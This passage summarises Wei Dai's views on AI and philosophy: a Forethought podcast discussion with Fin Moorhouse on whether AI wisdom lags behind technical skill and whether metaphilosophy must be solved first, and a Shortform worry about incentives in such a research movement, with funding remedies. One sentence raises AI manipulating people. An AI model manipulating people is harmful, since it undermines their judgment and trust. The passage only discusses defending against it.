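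Dai discussed the same uncertainty with Fin Moorhouse on the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation. Among other topics, they considered whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, and whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. If AI does lag, it would be a serious mistake to leave metaethics to it because human researchers are better rewarded for other work.

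But in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai worries that a movement to solve problems like these would create a group of people whose incomes and status depended on believing they had good solutions. Dai suggests that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades, judging by fields such as metaethics. People in such a movement might resist the conclusion that the problems need more time than AI developers are allowing. A funder could weaken this pressure by paying researchers the same salary whether they defend or abandon their earlier answers, and by awarding prizes to people who find a serious mistake in their own published work.
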